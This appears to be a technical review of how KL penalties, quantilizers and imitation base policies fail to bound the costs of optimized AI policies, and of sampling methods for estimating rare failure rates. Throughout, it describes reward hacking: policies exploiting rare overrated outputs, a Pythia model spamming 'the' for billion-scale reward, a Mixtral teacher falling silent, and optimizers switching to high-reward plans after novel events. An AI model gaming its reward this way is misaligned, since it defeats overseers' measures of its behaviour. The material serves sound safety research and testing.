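Light-tailed errors do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility keeps growing as the KL penalty weakens. They concede that independence probably fails in practice, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. They give the example of a reward model that is correct on average at every level of quality but noisy on middling outputs. Strong selection on its scores chooses middling outputs, because only those can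 receive very high scores by mistake.

Quantilizers can waste optimization in the same way. Kwa and colleagues study a policy that draws from the base policy's outputs above a reward threshold, which amounts to quantilization. If the reward's errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, average utility returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. The absence of a gain in gold reward from a quantilizer with a tiny $q$ is therefore no evidence either way about whether its cap on costs failed.

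### When the cost is heavy-tailed

The theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, so it covers cost as well as reward, although the paper doesn't apply it to cost. If the scores in the table are read as costs, a policy at 0.02 nats can have an average cost of 16.5, eleven times the base policy's. A quantilizer at the same KL divergence keeps 98% of the base distribution, and its average cost is at most 1.53.

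Larger thresholds make the comparison worse. If costs above a billion are possible, a policy can exceed a billion once in 100,000 outputs and average about 15,000 per output, at a KL divergence of only 0.0005 nats. A test of 10,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of containing no such failures. Real costs have some maximum, so the average is bounded, but that bound comes almost entirely from the maximum and not from the KL divergence.

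The quantilizer's bound and the factor of $n$ for best-of-n hold for any tail shape, provided that the base policy's average cost is finite. A chi-squared limit also bounds the average cost if the cost has finite variance under the base policy. In the example the variance is 0.75, so a chi-squared limit of 0.02 allows the average cost to rise by at most $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.12. If the tail were $x^{-2}$, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared limit would give no bound on the average. According to the forum post, models of financial returns often have infinite variance, so a chi-squared limit could fail to bound the average cost of a trading system.

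A tester who wants to rely on a KL figure should therefore grade costs on the base policy's outputs and plot their exceedance curve on log-log axes. A power-law tail such as $x^{-3}$ appears as a straight line, while an exponential tail bends steeply downwards. The grading scale must have no ceiling, because a limit on the score makes every tail look light. The plot covers only the range of costs in the sample, so the tester also needs an argument about the worst outcome the system could physically cause.

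### Whether current reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used them to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether that tail was heavy by the stricter definition. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's text, since a real language model is a more sensible base policy than random tokens. Their automated search for high-scoring text supports those results. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would raise average reward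 by only about 0.02, despite a large KL divergence from the base policy.

An event must happen at least once in about 5,300 outputs to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 16,000. A reward model that hugely overrates one output in a million would therefore look light-tailed in such a test. The experiment also measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores could in principle hide heavy-tailed errors that offset heavy-tailed true utility, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. None of the reward models measured real-world costs, so the shape of their scores is not evidence about the tail of those costs.

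Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also observe that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack a frozen reward model by sending it token sequences directly, including sequences that decode to nonsense. When they trained with a KL penalty, the rewards developed a clearly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's.

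That result is a reason to look for spikes, but it doesn't show that the theorem's condition holds. The condition concerns tails under the base policy, and Zhang and colleagues measured tails under a policy that was already exploiting the reward model. A tester can measure both by recording the reward distribution and the highest-scoring outputs before training and at regular points during it.

### Why a small distance from an imitator can mislead

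The second result concerns the base policy. Designers want to keep a system close to people they trust, but the base policy is usually a model that predicts what those people would do. Because KL divergence does not behave like ordinary distance, the system's policy and the people can both be close to the model while the system's policy is infinitely far from the people.

Cohen and colleagues use an example with two outcomes to prove that a policy can stay close to an accurate imitator without staying close to the person being imitated. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is then about 0.001 nats, so the imitator looks very accurate. An optimized policy that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes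 does what the person never does. If the policy is allowed some KL divergence from the imitator, it can take the harmful action far more often than the imitator does.

Ordinary training tends to produce this situation. It minimizes the divergence of the data from the model, which penalizes a model heavily for ruling out things that people do but only slightly for giving a little probability to things they never do. A cautious learner will give harmful actions some probability even if it sees none in 1,000 examples, because their true rate may not be zero.

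### New situations and simple plans

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem describes how an optimizer could exploit this caution. It assumes an idealized imitator, a Bayesian learner that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit of program length halves the hypothesis's initial weight.

For any hypothesis that fits the data and any simple event that has never happened, there is a twin hypothesis under which people behave as the original predicts until the event happens, and from then on do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. The twin takes a few more bits to describe, because it must also specify the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. The data fit both hypotheses equally well, so they can't lower the twin's weight relative to the original.

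If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the twins about one millionth of its total weight. Once the event happens, a policy that follows the high-reward plan has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long the plan runs and whatever the trusted people would have done. The 20 bits is only an illustration, because the real number depends on the programming language and on how predictable the history has been.

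More training data helps very little. With more data, the simplest event that has not yet occurred can take longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real system is such a learner, and some real imitators become more certain, not less, in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to copy demonstrations of robotic control. Away from the demonstrations, the networks became almost certain of a single action. A KL penalty then pulls the optimized policy strongly towards that action, which may be a poor one.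 In those situations a large KL divergence doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, just as a small divergence from the Bayesian imitator doesn't show that it is safe.

Testers therefore need to know how a particular base policy behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They can find out by sampling it on prompts that differ from the training data in known ways, such as prompts with a new tool, an unusual market or an instruction that contradicts an earlier one.

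### What the Mixtral experiment adds

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument in an experiment where a language model playing a teacher learned to fall silent despite a limit on its KL divergence from Mixtral. They trained three policies with a 20-nat limit and four with a 10-nat limit, then discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had not learned to earn much reward.

The policies used much of their KL limit in the first few replies, and empty replies after that added little KL. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into each conversation. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without changing the total KL limit, the 20-nat policy sent empty replies more often, while the 10-nat policy sent them about as often as before. The average KL per token fell for both policies, so it did not reveal the increase in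 empty replies.

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85%. The harm was mild, a teacher who seems condescending, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the experiment confirms only some steps of their argument. In particular, silence is simple, but not because it earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues did not count how often real teachers fall silent. A tester could measure the failure rate in records of the trusted people, in samples from the base policy and in samples from the optimized policy. If the base policy fails more often than the people do, the imitator has added risk. Plotting KL against position in the output would also help, because a switch to a simple plan shows up as a burst of KL at the start followed by almost none.

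### Bounded rewards and stricter penalties

One remedy for heavy-tailed reward errors is to clip every reward to a fixed range, although this can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. A bounded reward combined with a KL penalty protects better than a KL limit alone, because the $\exp(R/\beta)$ ceiling for the optimal policy then also limits how much expected cost can grow, even when costs are heavy-tailed.

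The clipping has to apply to each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues warn against instead passing the *average* reward through a function that levels off. Once such an objective is nearly at its maximum, a policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence to almost zero than by raising the average reward further, and it can do this without losing reward by producing rare, hugely overrated outputs. A tester should ask for the reward code, because either design could be summarized as "bounded reward".

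Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The forum post suggests capping the ratio for each action, as a quantilizer does. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the KL divergence, at $\alpha = 2$ it is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

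They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by raising each proxy reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs, but at a power of 8 it turns a score of 3 into 6,561. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed. With $\alpha$ between 2 and 10, gold reward was much more stable and usually levelled off.

The stability in these evaluations is weak evidence about rare failures, because each one averaged a stronger model's scores over 128 prompts. Part of the stability may come from a stronger penalty at higher $\alpha$, since the penalty coefficient was the same for every $\alpha$ and the Rényi divergence of a given policy never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also requires tails that fall at least as fast as $\exp(-(x/k)^\theta)$ for some positive $k$ and $\theta$. Power-law tails, which describe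 wealth and many financial losses, fall more slowly, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### An imitator that asks for help

For the problem with imitators, Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted person that remains plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. Suppose there are two plausible hypotheses:

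| | Action A | Action B | Harmful action | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second hypothesis | 60% | 39% | 1% | |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person, so it never takes an action that the person never takes.

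This repairs the base policy, but KL divergence is still an average, so a policy within the limit can make the trusted person's rare failures far more common. The method also needs people available to help, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but where catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

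Other work also relies on a mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that tries to maximize the chance of never making an irreparable error and can ask a mentor what to do. They assume that an action the mentor considers safe is probably also safe in similar situations. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent believe that rewards could fall to a large negative value, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes that might lead to such a loss, and a mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold. They prove that the optimizing policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has.

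That guarantee ends after a mentor has triggered the event, even once and by accident. A tester should therefore search the mentors' records for each severe failure on the list, and measure how often the agent asks for help and what happens when nobody answers. On the forum LessWrong, some readers of Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that any method tied to human behaviour gives up the unusual steps that a superhuman solution might need. Cohen and colleagues agree that KL regularization could limit superhuman performance.

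### Policies that exist and policies that training finds

Both theorems prove that a dangerous or useless policy exists within a KL limit, but not that training will produce it. Kwa and colleagues describe their low-KL policies as one of several families of high-scoring policies. They expect that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could let true utility grow too. They are more worried about training that adjusts the penalty to hold KL at a fixed target. There, they think true utility would probably end up near the base policy's level, because making rare exploits more extreme raises the average reward with less KL divergence than writing better answers does.

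One commenter on the forum post argued that training can reinforce an enormous reward only after encountering it, so developers could catch such cases as outliers. In response, the post was edited to call detection "difficult" instead of "impossible". The remaining concern is that a future system could work out how its reward is calculated and use an exploit it never tried in training.

Kwa and colleagues show one case in which training found an exploit. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a KL target of 0.5 and added a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Late in training, the model wrote completions consisting mostly of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this. The exploit was easy to find because ordinary text contains the word. An exploit that the base policy produces once in a billion outputs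 might never occur in training.

A tester therefore needs evidence from training as well as from the finished policy. The training log should keep the highest-reward outputs in full, with their unclipped proxy rewards, so that someone can read them. The log should also record how many outputs were sampled during training, which indicates how rare an exploit training could have found by chance. If training sampled 10 million outputs, it had about a 1% chance of finding an exploit that occurs once in a billion outputs, unless earlier training had already made the exploit more common.

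## Estimating a rare failure rate by sampling

Every upper bound on an optimized policy's failure rate depends on a measured rate, usually the base policy's. The simplest way to measure that rate is to sample outputs and count the failures. When failures are too rare to count, a tester can reweight outputs already sampled, or sample from a policy that fails more often and correct for the difference. All of these methods need a judge to decide which outputs are failures, and when failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures.

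### A yes/no rule and a judge that makes mistakes

The tester counts an outcome as a failure if it meets the severity cut-off fixed before the test. For a trading system, a failure could be any set of orders that moves a share price by more than 5% within a minute. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes important data. The tester can tell whether the agent deleted the data, even if nothing measures how close it came to doing so.

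Angell and colleagues count an output as harmful if their judge scores it at 0.75 or more out of 1. One output with exactly that score noted that forging identity documents is illegal and then listed general steps for doing it. With a higher cut-off, it would not have counted as harmful.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs as failures. If it catches all 10 real failures in a million outputs, it also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the flags are false, and the flag rate is about a hundred times the failure rate.

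Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't work at this scale. To get a standard error equal to half the failure rate, the tester would have to know the false alarm rate to within 0.5% of its value. Measuring it that precisely takes about 40 million outputs known to be harmless.

Reviewing the flags does work, because there are only 1,010. Suppose a slower, more careful second judge reads them all and wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the harmless ones. That leaves 10 false alarms and the 10 real failures, and a person can read all 20. This assumes the two judges make different mistakes. If both are similar models with similar instructions, the second may confirm most of the first one's false alarms, leaving people hundreds of outputs to read.

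Reviewing flagged outputs cannot recover failures that the first judge missed, so that judge should flag anything doubtful. Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs is a weak check for missed failures. If 1,000 of them turn out to be harmless, the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are failures, and that bound is 300 times the rate in question. Planting known failures among the outputs is a better check. If the judge catches 48 of 60, it misses about a fifth, and the tester should divide the confirmed count by 0.8.

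Planted failures need to be as hard to spot as real ones. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that a judge does not detect, so some planted failures should be disguised.

### Counting failures in a plain sample

The formula for the rarest failure that an experiment could detect also works in reverse. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ independent outputs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because a policy with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs 3 million clean outputs. If some failures turn up, the required number grows:

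| Failures found | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Outputs needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

The judge's errors increase the review work and the sample size needed. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, someone has to review about 3,000 flags from a sample of 3 million even if the policy never fails. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, a sample with no detected failures has to contain 3.75 million outputs rather than 3 million.

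The tester should fix $n$ in advance. A developer who finds a failure, changes the system and tests again has to start a new count, and should report both tests. Otherwise the developer could keep retesting until one test shows no failures by luck, and report only that one.

The limit also applies only to the prompts in the sample. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request about making a person feel inferior, their estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when the wording changed. Three million answers to the original wording would have shown almost nothing about the reworded request. Drawing a new prompt for each output is therefore better than sampling a few prompts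 many times, although extrapolating to prompts outside the test is a separate problem.

Plain sampling can take much more compute for an optimized policy than for its base policy, because each optimized output requires many base outputs. Three million outputs require 30 million base outputs for a 0.1-quantilizer that discards everything below the top tenth, and 300 million for best-of-100.

### One base sample for many optimization strengths

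The base outputs already contain most of the information that the tester needs. The ranks and exponential weights that estimate an amplification factor also give the failure rate itself. For a quantilizer, it is the share of failures among the top fraction $q$ of base outputs. For the KL-regularized optimum, it is the weighted share of failures:

$$\hat p_\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, e^{r(x_i)/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r(x_i)/\beta}}$$

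Here $f_i$ is 1 if output $x_i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Best-of-$n$ has its own formula, which uses the rank of each failure in the pool. The tester can therefore estimate a whole curve of failure rate against optimization strength from one pool of outputs that the judge has graded once. With several prompts, the tester ranks or weights the outputs to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts.

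Research on rare events uses the same exponential weighting for a different purpose. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses it to make a rare event common, then divides out the weights to recover the original probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on human feedback with a KL penalty has the same kind of objective as rare-event sampling. Tests of mild optimization keep the weights, because the weighted distribution is the policy being tested.

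Consider a hypothetical sample of a million base outputs to one prompt. The proxy rewards are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After review, 20 outputs are failures. Ten of them score −0.5, six score 1, three score 2 and one scores 3.5. Counting failures above each cut-off gives the quantilizer's curve:

| $q$ | Outputs kept | Failures kept | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper limit |
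|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 in a million | 29 in a million |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 10 | 20 in a million | 34 in a million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 4 | 40 in a million | 92 in a million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 in a million | 470 in a million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

The estimated failure rate drops to zero in the last row only because the sample for that row contains no failures. The true rate there could be as high as the upper limit of 3%. The curve needs to show the upper limits as well as the estimates, because the estimates alone would make very strong quantilization look safe.

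One could extend the curve to $q = 0.001$ by scoring 10 million new base outputs with the reward model and having the judge evaluate only the top 10,000.

### When the weights collapse

In the KL-regularized case no output drops out completely, but a few outputs can carry almost all the weight. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted outputs that would give about the same precision. If the weights are $w_i$, it is

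$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For a large number $N$ of base outputs, the effective sample size is about $N/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy from the base policy. For a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ of base outputs, this is $Nq$, the number of outputs the tester keeps.

The next table uses the same million outputs, with $\beta$ in standard deviations of the reward. The last column applies the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ to the 20 failures alone.

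| $\beta$ | KL, nats | Estimated failure rate | Effective sample size (long run) | Effective number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 20 in a million | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 47 in a million | 368,000 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 177 in a million | 18,300 | 1.4 |
| 0.33 | 4.5 | 418 in a million | 123 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | No usable estimate | Below 1 | 1.0 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the failure that scored 3.5 supplies 84% of the weight on failures, even though the effective sample size is more than 18,000. Without that failure in the sample, the estimate would have been about 29 in a million instead of 177. The tester should report the effective number of failures next to every point on the curve, because it shows this problem much more clearly than the effective sample size does.

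The effective sample size that a tester calculates from real data will also be larger than the long-run figure. At $\beta = 0.33$, a typical sample of a million gives several hundred instead of 123, because the outputs with the largest weights are too rare to appear in it. At $\beta = 0.25$, the optimized policy's typical reward is 4 standard deviations above the base average, and only about 30 of the million base outputs score that high.

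Where the weights have collapsed, the tester has to calculate an upper bound from the base failure rate or test the optimized policy directly. The same applies if the base sample contains no failures, since every point on the curve would then be zero.

The curve also describes the ideal optimum, which a trained network only approximates. A modest direct test can check whether the curve fits the trained policy, at a value of $\beta$ where the curve predicts enough failures to count. At $\beta = 1$, it predicts about 9 failures in 200,000 outputs. If the trained policy produces 30, the curve does not describe that policy.

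A tester who can read both models' probabilities can instead estimate the trained policy's failure rate from the base outputs. Each output $x$ gets the weight $\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)$, where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ the base policy, and the estimate is the average of weight times failure label. This doesn't assume that training reached the optimum. It still misses any failure absent from the base sample, even one the trained policy produces often.

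### Importance sampling

That last calculation is a case of *importance sampling*, which estimates a rate under one distribution from samples of another. The method is more useful if the samples come from a distribution in which failures are common, called the *proposal*. Let $\pi$ be the policy under test, $g$ the proposal and $f(x)$ the failure label. Multiplying and dividing by $g(x)$ gives

$$p = \sum_x \pi(x) f(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{g(x)}\,f(x)$$

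The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from $g$. The tester therefore draws $N$ outputs from the proposal and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

This estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the policy can. Suppose a policy has a single failing output, with a probability of one in a million, and the proposal produces it half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000002. If 50 of 100 outputs from the proposal are failures, the estimate is $50 \times 0.000002/100$, or one in a million. Plain sampling would typically need a million outputs to produce the failure once.

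Yang and colleagues split the error of such an estimate into two parts. If $s$ is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-s}{s} + \frac{\chi^2_{\text{fail}}}{s}\right]$$

The first term is large when the proposal rarely fails. The second term depends on $\chi^2_{\text{fail}}$, the chi-squared divergence between the policy's mix of failures and the proposal's. This divergence is zero if the proposal makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor.

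Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 million outputs with plain sampling. With a proposal that fails half the time and produces exactly the right mix of failures, it takes 100. If the mix is wrong and $\chi^2_{\text{fail}}$ is 10, it takes 2,100.

Choosing the right mix is hard for language models because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each token. Over 200 tokens, a ratio of 1.05 at every token gives a weight of about 17,000, while a ratio of 0.95 gives about 0.00004.

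### What Angell and colleagues measured

Angell and colleagues first showed how much a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 unmodified harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request, they recorded the answer from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

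| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The rankings also changed with the number of samples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests beyond that.

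The percentages on the right depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flag even with no real failures. Olmo-3-7B's rate of 17.9% is some reassurance, because it means the judge raised at most about one false alarm per 50,000 of that model's answers, if false alarms are spread evenly over requests. The judge may wrongly flag other models' answers more often, so the flagged answers are worth reading before anyone relies on the 74%.

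Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of each model as the proposal, one more willing to comply with harmful requests. They blended the copy with the original model to keep the two similar. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings likely to give the steadiest estimates, then drew 1,000 answers from the proposal for each request.

The importance sampling estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

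These comparisons support the method down to failure rates of roughly one in 10,000. Smaller estimates can't be checked with 10,000 plain samples, and the comparison left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. The figure of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is therefore an extrapolation. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester with only a chat interface can't use it.

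To apply importance sampling to a mildly optimized policy, the tester changes only the numerator of the weight. For a quantilizer, the weight is $\pi_0(x)/(q\,g(x))$ for outputs above the reward cut-off and zero below it. For the KL-regularized optimum, it is $\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)/(Z\,g(x))$. The tester can estimate the cut-off from an ordinary sample of the base policy, and can estimate $Z$ the same way unless $\beta$ is so small that a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

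We can again use one set of proposal outputs to estimate the failure rate at several optimization strengths, but the proposal must produce failures that score well on the proxy reward, because optimization selects those. A proposal built to imitate the base policy's typical failures may rarely produce them.

### Rarer events, in smaller models

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They built the proposal by adjusting a copy of the model's weights in steps, each of which made the event more common. A penalty kept the copy from concentrating on a few versions of the event.

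They criticize the method of Angell and colleagues because building its proposal requires examples of the failure, and collecting those examples can itself be a rare-event problem. They instead use a separate search signal. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the signal could reward any output that contains the delete command. Many such outputs would not be real failures, but the yes/no rule removes them afterwards. A signal that misses some of the real failures is worse, because the proposal may then almost never produce them.

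The tests covered more than 300 events, each with an independently estimated reference probability, in two models: GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). In one group of events, particular tokens appear in the output. For events in this group with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation used to build the proposal.

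After that preparation, 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than one in 10 million, so typically 19 out of 20 estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the reference. This is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not an amplification factor of 3 from one of 10.

Dorman and colleagues estimated the lowest probabilities, using the smallest model. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a language model trained on simple children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Their main results come from a single opening line about a forest. The method starts from one completion, cuts it at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule favours unusual readability scores, and a final reweighting step corrects the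 estimated probabilities for that preference.

The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* on the ICML website reports that 8 million generations were enough to study completions with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Direct sampling with a similar number of tokens gave about 4 million completions, too few to confirm frequencies much below one in a million. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their sampling runs, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that those estimates are probably the right order of magnitude.

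Yang and colleagues are more doubtful. When they ran this method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them. They think this is because small edits to a text rarely produce a failure that looks nothing like the original. The method may therefore work for a score that rises gradually, such as reading difficulty, and fail for an isolated event. Its tail estimates should be tested on events of known probability before anyone uses them in a safety case.

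Reading the rare completions showed that many of those scored as hardest to read were long repetitions of the same syllable, to which the model nevertheless gave a high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest that counting repeated tokens could be an easy way to get an early warning. A tester looking for severe failures could likewise read the sampled failures to learn what they look like and improve the judge.

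### Rare prompts and multilevel splitting

Some failures are rare because the prompts that cause them are rare. Wu and Hilton study this case with models that always output the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. They generate prompts by drawing each token independently, for example from hexadecimal characters or English words, and estimate how often the model outputs a given token.

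"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested models with one, two and four layers on eight prompt distributions. For each combination, it picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It measured those probabilities on about 4.3 billion random prompts ($2^{32}$), but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs ($2^{16}$). With that few runs, plain sampling would usually never produce the target token.

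Wu and Hilton tested four methods. Two are versions of importance sampling, which search for prompts that trigger the target token, using gradients to decide which tokens to change. The other two do not search for such prompts. The better of these, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, splits the model's internal state just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so $n$ real samples give $n^2$ artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of artificial samples that produce the target token.

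Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate overall. But importance sampling returns zero when its search finds no triggering prompt. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Searching for a prompt that produces one particular hash would fail, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

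Estimates of zero also make the methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton measure the error of an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ as $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7 and one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, but the error is undefined for an estimate of zero. To avoid this, they fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester doesn't have when the failure rate is unknown.

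*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this measure with one that stays finite at zero. The new measure is still a *proper* score, meaning an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The tester chooses how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

They also introduce a new estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. The method needs a score for how close a sample is to failing. Here, that score is the target token's output value minus the highest value among the other tokens. In a simplified version that keeps a tenth of the samples each time, the steps are:

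1. Draw 1,000 samples and score each one.
2. Keep the best 100 and take their lowest score as the new threshold. The chance of passing it is about one in ten.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure, then multiply the chances together.

Six rounds, each with a one-in-ten chance, give an estimate of one in a million. Parulekar and Liu apply the procedure to the model's internal state instead of its text, because small changes are easier to make there. They repeated Wu and Hilton's tests on the same three models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zero estimates but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Multilevel splitting was less biased, but its errors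 varied more from token to token.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone deciding whether a policy is safe enough to deploy would reasonably penalize underestimates more heavily.

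The reference values are also imprecise. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts produce it about four times, so the estimate treated as the true probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. Multilevel splitting assumes that the model's internal states follow a particular distribution, and it may count states that no real prompt can produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its results as diagnostic evidence and not as a safety certificate.

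Multilevel splitting can work on much larger models if the tester applies it to prompts. Eshra and colleagues did this with ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' responses. They raised the threshold on response length in stages and estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. Length suits the method because it increases gradually, so the tester can set intermediate thresholds. A market crash or a deleted database may have no intermediate stages to measure, and the tester would then need a substitute, such as the size of the largest order that the system considered.

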